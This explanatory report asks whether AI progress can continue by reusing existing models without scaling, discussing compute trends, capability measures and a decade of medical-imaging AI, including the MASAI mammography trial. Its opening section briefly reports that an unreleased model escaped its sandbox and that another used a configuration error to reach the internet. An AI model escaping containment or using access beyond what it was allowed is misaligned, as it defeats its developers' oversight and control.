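# Whether AI progress can continue by applying existing models to new domains without scaling

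## What it means to apply existing models without scaling

Many of the best-known advances in artificial intelligence since 2012 came from scaling, which means training larger models on more data with more computing power. Progress can also come from applying existing models, or the methods behind them, to new uses such as reading medical scans, forecasting the weather or doing office work, without making the largest models any larger. The two usually happen together, so it is hard to tell how much each contributes. If the computing power used in the largest training runs stopped growing, nearly all further progress would have to come from new uses. Whether progress could continue this way, and for how long, was mostly a theoretical question until 2026.

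OpenAI paused its training twice that year. It first paused in August, after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the sealed-off environment where developers run models they don't yet trust (Heath, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, 2026). It paused again in September, when a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet (The Jakarta Post, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). By late October, OpenAI had resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced systems under tighter rules (KSL, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*).

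Anthropic, OpenAI's close rival, then slowed down without an incident forcing it to. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on 30 November that the company had put off training its next model "by at least six weeks, from November to January", in a passage reproduced in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). Smaller research runs continue, and Anthropic may extend the delay in January if its security work lags, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Also on 30 November, OpenAI's leaders called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. No law yet requires any of this, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios column. Amodei calls a full stop "infeasible and undesirable". Lifland (2026) quotes that line in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the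 Frontier, Part 2"* and disagrees, calling for a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible.

Anthropic's pause may not be much of a pause. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one, and that the company released new versions of two models on 9 November, during the supposed delay. Still, it differs from OpenAI's autumn pause, which held up the internal use of existing models as well as the development of new ones. Anthropic's affects only its next large model and leaves the current ones in use, so it is a small, short example of applying existing models without scaling.

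### Training compute and what it buys

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. To train it, developers feed it text, compare its prediction of the next token (a word or piece of a word) with the actual next token, and adjust the parameters to improve the prediction. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that training GPT-3 (2020) took 3×10²³ FLOP and training GPT-4 (2023) took 2×10²⁵.

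Training begins with pretraining on a very large general dataset, which produces the base model. Developers then usually fine-tune the base model by training it further on a smaller dataset for a particular purpose. This later stage also includes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process rewards successful attempts. Fine-tuning can take little data and compute because of transfer, which means that what the model learned from general text improves its work on the new task.

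A trained model needs computing power every time somebody runs it. This inference compute can grow while training compute stays fixed, for example when a user lets the model reason at length or try a problem a hundred times. Repeated tries require a scaffold, a program around the model that gives it tools, memory, further attempts and checks on its answers.

What does more training compute buy? The direct answer is a lower loss, the standard measure of how badly the model predicts text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that, when developers choose model size and data sensibly, loss falls as a power of compute:

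L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.05

Here C is the training compute and C₀ is a constant that depends on the data. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, a fall of about 11 per cent. Halving the loss would take 2²⁰, or about a million, times the compute. The formula is only a fit to experiments. Willison (2024) recorded Amodei's comment that scaling laws are "not laws of the universe" but "empirical regularities", and that he would bet on them but was not certain. The loss also cannot fall to zero, because some of any text is unpredictable, and nobody knows how low it can go.

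The case for spending ten times as much money to lower a model's loss by 11 per cent rests on the new abilities that come with the lower loss. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a November 2026 essay by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, gives the losses of OpenAI's base models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. GPT-3.5, the model under the first ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99. GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91 and could make productive use of step-by-step reasoning. A later model, at about 0.76, began to resolve open problems in mathematics. Nobody had predicted which ability would appear at which loss, and Pachocki does not claim to know what further reductions will bring.

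That makes the effect of a halt hard to estimate, because a halt would also prevent abilities that no one can yet list. The causal story is open to doubt, though. thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, accepts the account of the mathematics but notes that nearly everything about these models was improving at the same time, so a correlation with loss proves little. Pachocki concedes that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its loss at all, so some progress happens outside pretraining. He also proposes that developers agree not to go below certain loss values until they can monitor their systems better. Such a limit would come close to the scenario here, in which base models stop improving but developers can still build on them.

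### Four ways to apply what exists

People who say that AI could advance by "applying what we have" mean at least four different things by it.

The simplest way to apply an existing model is to use it unchanged. General-purpose models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini are trained on broad data and offered for any task, so a doctor can give one a chest scan and ask what is wrong. Researchers call a model used this way frozen because its parameters don't change. The only additions are the question and the inference compute.

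Developers can also build a scaffold around the frozen model. If the task allows a verifier, meaning a test or program that automatically checks or scores answers, the scaffold can collect thousands of attempts and keep the best. This may succeed where a single attempt would fail. The expense then comes from inference rather than training, and it can be large.

Fine-tuning changes a model's parameters but keeps most of what the model learned in pretraining. OpenAI made Codex, an early code-writing system, by fine-tuning GPT-3.

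Finally, a team can train a new model, from scratch or nearly so, on data from one field, using established methods and a modest amount of compute. This is "applying what exists" only in a loose sense. Unlike the first three ways, it reuses a method rather than a model, and the new model may contain no parameters from an older one.

Reusing a model means relying on the abilities it already has. If base models stop improving, those abilities are fixed, though some may not have been put to use yet. Reusing a method doesn't require a general-purpose model, but it does require a field with plenty of good data and a clear training target, and many fields lack one or the other. The resulting system also tends to be useful only in that field.

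The line between applying an existing model and scaling is blurry, especially for reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* lists three changes that arrived within the same few months: more inference compute, heavier reinforcement learning after pretraining, and models that write out their reasoning. More inference compute leaves the model itself unchanged. Reinforcement learning, however, can consume a great deal of training compute, and a developer that holds pretraining compute fixed while using ten times as much for reinforcement learning is still scaling, just at a different stage. This report therefore counts fine-tuning as reuse only while its compute stays small relative to the pretraining that came before it. Inference compute may grow, but the increase must be counted against any gain it produces.

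### A forecast from 2022 and what happened instead

The idea that applications would take over from scaling predates the current pauses. Lohn and Musser (2022) set it out in *AI and Compute*, a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University. They started from OpenAI's 2018 finding that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown by a factor of about 11.5 a year. They then calculated what it would cost to continue that trend.

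The projection measured compute in petaFLOPS-days, each the work of a machine that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second for a whole day (8.6×10¹⁹ FLOP). Renting Google's chips for one petaFLOPS-day cost about $450, which put GPT-3 at about $1.65 million, a deliberately low estimate. On the trend, a model would already have cost over $450 million by the end of 2021. One model would cost as much as the $3.5 billion National Ignition Facility by October 2022, as much as the $13.25 billion search for the Higgs boson by May 2023, and more than the gross domestic product of the United States in June 2026. If the compute that a dollar buys doubled every four years, the cost would still pass US GDP in November 2026, and if it doubled every two years, in May 2027. A separate count of the chips gave a similar result, with a single model needing every GPU (the kind of chip that does most AI training) in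 every data centre for three years by the end of 2025.

Lohn and Musser argued that the growth in training compute had to slow within two or three years, if it had not already, because continuing it would mean spending a year's national income on a model. Progress would then have to depend more on other things. More efficient algorithms could help, but were unlikely to be enough on their own. Between 2012 and 2018, researchers cut the compute needed to match AlexNet, the image recogniser that set off the boom, by a factor of 25, while the compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold. Lohn and Musser put more hope in work on particular applications. Their main example was AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, which by their estimate cost only tens of thousands of dollars to train. They also expected developers to spend more effort fine-tuning large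 models than building larger ones, and suggested that this might be why GPT-4 was taking so long.

GPT-4 arrived fourteen months later. It used nearly seventy times the compute of GPT-3 but was still far below the old trend. The table compares that trend with Epoch AI's estimates for three models that were among the largest of their time. The trend values start from Lohn and Musser's figure for May 2020 (20,000 petaFLOPS-days) and double every 3.4 months.

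| Model and release | On the 3.4-month trend | Epoch AI's estimate | Trend exceeds estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, May 2020 | 1.7×10²⁴ FLOP | 3×10²³ FLOP | about 6 times |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 1.6×10²⁷ FLOP | 2×10²⁵ FLOP | about 80 times |
| Gemini Ultra, December 2023 | 9.6×10²⁷ FLOP | 5×10²⁵ FLOP | about 190 times |

The trend did break, but training compute kept growing at a lower rate. Epoch AI estimates that compute for notable and frontier models grew by a factor of four to five a year up to May 2024. Over four years, that multiplies compute by 256 to 625, compared with about 17,500 at the old rate. Epoch AI dates the slowdown at the frontier to around 2018, before GPT-3 and well before the CSET brief, but warns that the date depends on which models are included.

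Lohn and Musser were right that training compute could not keep growing at the old rate, and they had said that growth would probably slow rather than end abruptly. Their expectation that progress would come to depend more on algorithms and applications was less accurate, at least in the first few years. A fivefold increase every year is still very fast scaling, and Epoch AI attributes about two-thirds of the past decade's improvement in language models to scale. The years after 2022 are therefore limited evidence of what would happen if training compute stopped growing. At four to five times a year, compute grows by a factor of about 1.2 over the six weeks of Anthropic's delay.

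Those growth figures end in May 2024, and the evidence that followed was confusing. By early 2025, many people thought pretraining had stopped producing worthwhile gains. Two publications from that year gave readings that were reasonable at the time. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) described growing evidence that pretraining was hitting a wall and that companies were turning to reasoning at inference time. *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (Redwood Research, 2025) noted that the models with the largest known pretraining runs did not seem qualitatively much better than models trained with far less compute.

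OpenAI's loss figures suggest that progress from scaling may have been delayed, at least at that company, rather than exhausted. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, seven times as fast. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mainly to long-term research and investment in compute, and to a lesser extent to automation. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a forum comment based on informed guesswork, argues that the company had failed for two years to scale up its pretraining and then applied two years of accumulated research and spare compute at once. The sample of code behind the figures is small, and thezvi reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects an artefact of measurement. Even so, it would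 be rash to treat the years of slow progress as proof that scaling had run out.

Using the same figures, thezvi finds little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, and concludes that OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from work done after pretraining. Part of that work was reinforcement learning, which uses training compute of its own, so the period still involved some scaling. It may nevertheless be useful as a rough experiment, because it is the closest that frontier AI development has come to a period without scaling.

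### Three yardsticks for progress

Whether progress "continues" depends on what one measures, and people on different sides of this question often measure different things.

One measure is breadth, the number of fields in which AI matches human experts. No official index tracks this, so one has to count field by field, checking who the experts were and what the test was. Counting fields is also awkward because each field includes many different tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's agents (models that carry out multi-step work on their own) succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to serve models to users, although both are part of the laboratory's daily work.

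General capability is a second yardstick, and it has two common measures. The first is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 37 benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score, as Todd explains in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*. The second is the time horizon from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, runs models on the same set, and finds the task length at which a model succeeds at a stated rate, usually 50 or 80 per cent. A model with a 50 per cent horizon of two hours completes about half of the tasks that take a person two hours. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that growth in both measures sped up in 2024, by 90 per cent on the index and 40 per cent on the horizon.

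The two measures may share a fault, so their moving together may not corroborate either one. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, likens the index to IQ because modelling assumptions set the distance between scores, so a ten-point gain low on the scale need not equal a ten-point gain higher up. The post also suggests that the 2024 acceleration may come from benchmarks and models developing alongside each other. Epoch AI found no acceleration on one of the four measures it examined, a test that allows a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, but recent training has not concentrated on working under such limits. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from OpenAI's and Google's internal records that horizons on real, messy work are much shorter, and have grown more slowly, than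 METR's chart suggests.

The third yardstick is use, meaning how many people and firms adopt AI, how much of their work they do with it, and how much more they produce as a result. These measures can differ widely. The National cites a Stanford survey in which 88 per cent of organisations used AI in at least one business function in 2025, and an estimate by the Federal Reserve Bank of St Louis that generative AI accounted for 5.7 per cent of working hours that August. The gap between what existing models can do and what people use them for is often called an overhang.

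A gain on one measure need not show up on another. If a team trains a weather model that outperforms the best forecasters, breadth goes up by one field, but the Epoch index does not move, because none of its benchmarks involve weather maps and the weather model could not do the tasks they do contain. A better base model can raise the index without changing how offices work, because a firm still has to connect the model to its data, redesign the work around it and decide who is responsible for mistakes. Use can also rise for years with no change in capability. The National's columnist is describing this last possibility when he writes that companies would have an enormous backlog of valuable opportunities even if frontier development paused tomorrow. He may well be right, but a backlog in customer service and procurement is not evidence about whether a frozen model could master a new science.

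Scaling can also advance all three at once, which is a large part of its appeal. GPT-3 learned passable programming and some rudimentary music from general text, though its developers had not set out to teach it either. A team that trains domain-specific models needs separate data and a separate test of success for each field.

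## Medical image readers built from networks trained on everyday photographs

Reading medical images was one of the first specialist jobs that researchers tried to automate with networks built for something else. In 2016 and 2017, teams at Google and Stanford took networks trained to recognise dogs, vehicles and household objects, and retrained them on labelled medical images. They reported that the retrained networks read the images about as well as specialists, or better. The networks were small. Google's had about 22 million parameters, compared with 175 billion for GPT-3 four years later. Hospitals have had ten years to use the method, so there is a long record of its results.

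### How a photograph classifier becomes a disease detector

The starting point is ImageNet, a public collection of photographs, each labeled with the object it shows. The part that most teams used holds about 1.28 million pictures in 1,000 categories. A convolutional neural network, the standard design for images at the time, passes a picture through layers that each slide small filters over the output of the layer before. After training on ImageNet, many filters in the first layer respond to edges, and later layers combine these into larger patterns. The last layer gives a score for each of the 1,000 categories.

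*Dermatologist–level classification of skin cancer with deep neural networks* (Esteva, Kuprel and colleagues, 2017) gives a clear account of the conversion. The team took Inception-v3, a Google network already trained on ImageNet, and replaced its last layer with a new one whose outputs were skin diseases. The other layers started with the parameters they had learned from ImageNet. The team then shrank every skin picture to the 299 by 299 pixels that the network accepts, and fine-tuned all the layers on the labelled pictures. They also added rotated, cropped and flipped copies of each picture, because a mole's orientation does not affect its diagnosis.

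Disease is rare in most collections of scans, and a network can score well on such data by calling everybody healthy. Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues (2017), in *CheXNet*, dealt with this by weighting the errors. Their network estimates a probability p that a chest X-ray shows pneumonia, and training reduces the quantity

L = −w₊ · y · log p − w₋ · (1 − y) · log(1 − p)

Here y is 1 if the label is pneumonia and 0 if it isn't. The weight w₊ is the share of training images without pneumonia, and w₋ is the share with it. If one training image in 50 shows pneumonia, an error on an image with pneumonia counts 49 times as much as an equal error on an image without it.

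The finished network gives each image a score between 0 and 1, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a clinic refers the patient. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity, the share of diseased cases the test catches, but lowers specificity, the share of healthy cases it clears. To compare networks without choosing a threshold, researchers use the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen diseased image scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect test gives 1.

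### Three claims of expert-level reading

In *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm for Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*, Gulshan, Peng and colleagues (2016) set out to detect retinal damage caused by diabetes. They paid 54 ophthalmologists and senior trainees to grade 128,175 photographs of the back of the eye, with three to seven grades for each image. The graders averaged 9,774 images each, or roughly 530,000 gradings in total. The team trained ten copies of Inception-v3, starting from ImageNet parameters, and averaged their outputs.

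The system achieved an AUC of 0.991 on 9,963 images from American screening sites and 0.990 on 1,748 images from three French hospitals. At the threshold meant for screening, its sensitivity on the American images was 97.5 per cent and its specificity 93.4 per cent. About 8 per cent of those images showed disease that called for a referral. At that rate, a little over half of the images the system flagged would be true cases, and 99.8 per cent of those it cleared would be free of such disease.

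The improvement over older software was large. An earlier program had reached 96.8 per cent sensitivity on the French images, but its specificity was only 59.4 per cent, so it raised false alarms on about 41 per cent of the images without referable disease. Gulshan and colleagues' network had nearly the same sensitivity, 96.1 per cent, but raised false alarms on about 6 per cent of those images. The comparison is rough because the two studies defined the right answers differently, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

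Those right answers came from a vote among seven or eight ophthalmologists. On the American images that the majority judged referable, average agreement was 78 per cent, and all eight agreed on only a fifth of them. The network had learned to reproduce a consensus of specialists, and the test could not show whether it detected anything that most of them missed. Gulshan and colleagues warned that it might overlook other eye diseases, which nobody had trained it to find.

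Esteva and colleagues had a firmer standard for skin cancer, since biopsies had confirmed the diagnosis of every image in their main test. They trained their network on pictures from a dataset of 129,450 images covering 2,032 diseases, drawn from 18 online collections and Stanford's hospital. They then compared it with at least 21 dermatologists, who decided for each lesion whether to biopsy or treat it, or to reassure the patient. The network's AUC was above 0.91 on all three tasks, and most of the dermatologists did worse than the network at the same sensitivity or specificity. However, the tests were small, with 135, 130 and 111 images, and the team had removed blurred and distant pictures from them. The dermatologists also worked from images alone.

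The pneumonia claim was the weakest of the three. Rajpurkar and colleagues used 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients, with labels that a program had extracted from radiologists' written reports. Using the program was much cheaper than paying 54 doctors, but it could misread a report. For the test, four Stanford radiologists labelled 420 X-rays. The researchers scored the network and each radiologist against the labels of the other four readers, using F1, the harmonic mean of sensitivity and precision (the share of positive calls that are correct). The network scored 0.435, above the radiologists' average of 0.387 but below one radiologist's 0.442.

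All of those F1 scores are low, which reflects how often the readers disagreed about pneumonia. The difference between the network and the average radiologist, 0.051, had a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.005 to 0.084, so it only just excluded zero. The paper's title calls the network's performance "radiologist-level", but the comparison was with four radiologists doing only part of their job, with a single frontal view and no patient history. Rajpurkar and colleagues cite work suggesting that up to 15 per cent of accurate diagnoses need a view from the side.

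### How much the photographs helped

All three teams started from ImageNet parameters. Gulshan and colleagues say this sped up training and improved performance, but don't say by how much. *Transfusion* (Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2019) measured the effect by training the same networks twice, once from ImageNet parameters and once from random numbers. The table gives the AUC, in per cent, for detecting diabetic retinopathy with ResNet-50, a standard network of 23.6 million parameters.

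| Retinal photographs used for training | Starting from ImageNet | Starting from random numbers | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 94.6 | 92.2 | 2.4 |
| 10,000 | 94.8 | 93.3 | 1.5 |
| 50,000 | 95.7 | 95.3 | 0.4 |
| 100,000 | 96.0 | 95.9 | 0.1 |
| about 250,000 | 96.7 | 96.4 | 0.3 |

Pretraining on ImageNet photographs made little difference when medical images were plentiful, but when they were scarce it helped more than doubling their number. A pretrained network did better with 5,000 medical images than a randomly initialized one did with 10,000.

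Raghu and colleagues attribute much of pretraining's advantage on small datasets to ResNet-50 being too large for the task. A simpler network about a third of its size scored 93.6 when trained on 5,000 images from random starting weights, and pretraining on ImageNet added only 0.1 to 0.3 points. Their explanation is probably right, but a clinic with 5,000 images would still have got the best result from the large pretrained network.

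Size mattered little as well. On the full dataset, a network with 1.1 million parameters reached 95.8 per cent without pretraining on ImageNet. ResNet-50, which was pretrained and had about 22 times as many parameters, was less than one point ahead. Performance on everyday photographs was a poor guide to performance on retinal images. The small network was far worse at ImageNet, where its top five predictions included the right category 73.5 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for ResNet-50.

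Only part of the modest benefit of pretraining came from what the network had learned about images. In one experiment, the team replaced the ImageNet parameters in each layer with random numbers that had the same mean and variance. This destroyed every learned filter but kept the parameters at a sensible scale. On 10,000 images, the network then scored 94.4 per cent, compared with 94.8 with the real ImageNet parameters and 93.3 from an ordinary random start. Getting the scale right therefore produced about three-quarters of the gain.

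Reuse of the filters themselves was mostly limited to the lowest two layers or blocks of layers. In the first layer, edge filters that Raghu and colleagues wrote by hand worked as well as learned ones. Leaving the pretrained layers unchanged and training only a classifier on top takes the least compute of any kind of reuse, but on retinal images it gave worse results than fine-tuning on just 5,000 images.

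On chest X-rays, starting from ImageNet weights slightly raised ResNet-50's AUC for fluid in the lungs and lowered it for consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or pus), but both changes were small compared with the variation between training runs. This may be partly because X-rays are grey. *Transfer or Self-Supervised?* (2024) reviews evidence that ImageNet suits colour medical images better than grey ones, whose patterns look less like those in ordinary photographs. Some teams did not use ImageNet weights. *Feasibility and patient acceptability of a novel artificial intelligence-based screening model for diabetic retinopathy*, for example, describes a retinopathy detector that uses the Inception-v3 design but was trained from scratch on 58,790 images.

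By the distinctions drawn earlier in this report, these early medical image readers reused a method more than a model. Teams applied the network design and training procedure to medicine almost unchanged. The ImageNet parameters were convenient, but a team with enough scans could do without them. The labels had to be made anew, which took most of the human work. The experiments cover only 2010s networks and pretraining on photographs, so they don't settle what a model pretrained on hospital archives, or a general-purpose model, could contribute.

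### Few tests on the same patients

Dozens of similar claims followed. Xiaoxuan Liu of the University of Birmingham and colleagues collected them in *A comparison of deep learning performance against health-care professionals in detecting diseases* (2019), a systematic review of studies from 2012 to mid-2019. Their search returned 31,587 records, and 82 studies qualified. Only 25 tested the software on data from outside the sample used to develop it, and only 14 of those tested the software and clinicians on the same sample.

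In those 14 studies, taking the most accurate result from each, the software had a pooled sensitivity of 87.0 per cent, compared with 86.4 per cent for the clinicians. Specificity was 92.5 per cent for the software and 90.5 per cent for the clinicians. The confidence intervals overlap almost completely, which suggests that the two performed about equally well. Across the wider set of 69 studies with usable figures, sensitivity ranged from 9.7 to 100 per cent, so any particular product may be far from the average.

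The equal results may also overstate how well the software performs against clinicians. According to Medical Xpress' *First systematic review and meta-analysis suggests AI may be as effective as health professionals* (2019), only four studies gave the clinicians the additional information they would normally have about a patient. Not knowing whether a patient has a fever, for example, handicaps a radiologist but not the software, which never uses such facts. In the same article, Livia Faes of Moorfields Eye Hospital in London said there were hardly any trials in which doctors acted on the software's decisions and researchers tracked what happened to the patients.

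Larger comparisons on routine images appeared for retinopathy. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity in a nationwide screening program* covers 25,326 images from Thailand, with a panel of international retinal specialists setting the correct answers. The algorithm caught 97 per cent of the referable cases and the programme's human graders caught 74 per cent, at specificities of 96 and 98 per cent respectively. That advantage is much bigger than in Liu's 14 studies, perhaps partly because the algorithm was compared with the graders who staff a national programme. Matching the best specialists matters less in places where they don't read the images. But the comparison still used stored images, and it could not show whether patients ended up seeing better.

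### The MASAI mammography trial

The strongest clinical evidence comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening whose main result *The Lancet* published in January 2026. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues report on 105,934 women randomly assigned to one of two groups between April 2021 and December 2022. Two radiologists read every mammogram in the control group, as is standard in most European programmes.

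In the other group, a program called Transpara first gave each mammogram a risk score. One radiologist read those with low or intermediate scores, and two read those with high scores. The program also marked suspicious areas for them to check. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes Transpara as a convolutional network, the same broad family as the systems of 2016. The ASCO Post's *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate* reports that it was trained, validated and tested on a total of more than 200,000 mammograms.

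The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next appointment. They tend to be aggressive, and some are cancers that the readers missed.

| Result | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
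| Interval cancers of stage T2 or above | 38 | 48 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The first row comes from an earlier analysis of the same trial, which *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* (2026) summarises. Radiologists in the AI group also had 44 per cent less reading to do.

The trial found AI-supported reading "non-inferior" on interval cancers, which means only that any increase in their rate was smaller than 20 per cent, the largest the researchers had decided to tolerate before looking at the data. The estimated ratio of the rate in the AI-supported group to the rate in the other group was 0.88, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The top of that interval is below 1.20, so the trial could rule out an unacceptable increase. A programme that is short of radiologists could reasonably switch to AI-supported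 reading on this evidence.

The result doesn't establish that AI reduced interval cancers. There were 82 with AI and 93 without, in groups of about 53,000 women each. The confidence interval runs from a 35 per cent fall to an 18 per cent rise, and the p-value for a difference was 0.41. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* still gives 12 per cent fewer interval cancers as its headline finding, and the ASCO Post's headline also presents the difference as an established reduction. The falls in invasive and larger cancers are encouraging, but Gommers and colleagues present them as descriptive only.

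The rise in sensitivity is better supported (p = 0.031). Sensitivity here means screen-detected cancers as a share of screen-detected and interval cancers combined. In the AI group it was 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5 per cent. If interval cancers had stayed at the control group's 1.76, sensitivity would still have reached 78.4 per cent, so about two-thirds of the improvement came from finding more cancers at screening and only a third from having fewer interval cancers.

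Screening found roughly 75 more cancers in the AI group, but only eleven fewer were diagnosed in that group over the following two years, so most of the additional cancers would not have been diagnosed in that time without AI. Some were probably dangerous cancers caught early. Others may have been so slow-growing that they would never have caused harm, and finding those raises measured sensitivity while exposing women to unnecessary treatment. The European position paper leans towards a real benefit because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. The next screening rounds should help to settle the question. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer.

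Much of the saved work came from the decision to have one radiologist, rather than two, read most examinations. About 90 per cent of examinations in the AI group went to a single radiologist, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. If two radiologists read every examination, 100 examinations need 200 readings. If only ten get a second reader, they need 110, which is 45 per cent fewer. The software had to be good enough to pick out those ten. A radiologist still read every mammogram, and Gommers told The ASCO Post that the study does not support replacing health professionals with AI.

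### Ten years from test scores to clinics

In 2016, the year of the retinopathy study, the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would obviously outperform them within five years, or possibly ten. In 2021, MASAI was still enrolling women. Screening programmes are now short of radiologists. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias in the Radiological Interpretation of Breast Cancer Imaging* (2026) describes double reading as hard to sustain in several countries because they lack experienced staff. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* points out that recent guidelines extend screening to women in their forties and early seventies, so demand for radiologists is likely to grow.

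Hinton was closer to right about the narrow task of finding a given abnormality in a given kind of image, but he mistook that task for the radiologist's whole job. Staff shortages may also have mattered, because a hospital with too few radiologists has much more reason to use software to clear its backlog than to dismiss anyone.

Regulators approved AI products much faster than researchers produced evidence for them. By September 2019 the US Food and Drug Administration had approved more than 30 AI algorithms for health care, and its list has since passed a thousand, most of them for radiology. But the number of products on sale is a poor guide to how much hospitals use them. For breast screening, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening in multiple workflow settings* (2026) lists some clinics in the United States, Hungary and the capital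 region of Denmark as using AI. Lund University adds that many Swedish regions have started using it, and the trial's leader, Kristina Lång, says the technical work involves little more than connecting the software to existing systems. If installation is that easy, most of the delay in adoption must have had another cause, and the wait for trustworthy evidence is an obvious candidate.

One reason to wait was that good results in one place often failed to predict results in another. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues, 2026) pooled 14 studies of software reading mammograms alone, covering 1.2 million examinations. The average AUC was 0.89, but the expected range for a new study was 0.73 to 0.96. At 0.73, the software would give a healthy woman a higher cancer score than a woman with cancer in more than a quarter of such comparisons.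 Ciurescu and colleagues conclude that a screening programme has to test the software on its own patients before relying on it.

They also found no relation between a study's year of publication and its AUC (p = 0.79). The included studies date from 2019 onward, so this comparison covers about six years. A modest improvement could easily go undetected in fourteen studies of different populations, and later studies may have used harder tests. Still, if newer software had been steadily more accurate, some sign of it should have appeared.

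No study has measured how much of the field's progress came from bigger networks, more data or better use of existing models, but the evidence suggests that network size contributed little. In Raghu's experiments, using 22 times as many parameters raised AUC by less than one point. More data helped, but Gulshan and colleagues found that performance levelled off at about 60,000 images. They thought any further gain would come from more varied images, such as those from new clinics.

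The way a programme uses the software seems to have made a larger difference. In another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, one radiologist working with AI found 4 per cent more cancers than two radiologists did, and called back 4 per cent fewer women. MASAI found 29 per cent more cancers, with no change in false positives. After Denmark's programme introduced AI, cancers found rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 screens and false positives fell from 2.39 to 1.63 per cent. These programmes screened different women and did not all use the same software, so the way they used it may not explain all of the variation.

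Study design probably also explains some of the variation. Ciurescu and colleagues note that the larger and more precise gains come from non-randomised studies, as one would expect if those comparisons were partly unfair. In the five non-randomised studies they pooled, AI-supported reading found 22 per cent more cancers, with a confidence interval of 8 to 37 per cent. In the three randomised or paired trials, it found 13 per cent more, with a confidence interval from 17 per cent fewer to 55 per cent more.

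The accuracy of these systems rose sharply when developers first applied the method to medicine, and there is little sign that it has risen much since. But the benefit to patients and hospitals was still growing ten years later. Each new use has also had to start almost from scratch. Half a million gradings of retinas did not help with mammography, for which developers needed 200,000 scans and researchers had to run a separate trial.

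## General-purpose and hospital-trained models reading scans

The retina and skin-cancer models of 2016 and 2017 needed new labels and new training for each disease. A frozen general-purpose model needs neither. Since 2025, researchers have tested such models, with no special training in radiology, alongside radiologists on difficult cases. Over the same period, groups in the United States and China trained much smaller models on hospital archives, which general-purpose models have mostly not been trained on.

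### Fifty hard cases

In *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) set out to build a test that separates experts from beginners. Radiologists and trainees at several institutions sent in cases. Two board-certified radiologists chose 50 X-rays, CT scans and MRI scans, each with one clear diagnosis that a reader could reach from the image alone. The team kept the images private, and a reverse image search found no copies in public datasets. Four radiologists, four trainees and five AI models named the single most specific diagnosis for each case. An exact answer earned one point and a partly correct answer half a point.

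| Reader | Score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Board-certified radiologists | 83% | 75–90% |
| Radiology trainees | 45% | 39–52% |
| GPT-5 | 30% | 20–42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29% | 19–39% |
| OpenAI o3 | 23% | 14–33% |
| Grok-4 | 12% | 6–19% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1% | 0–3% |

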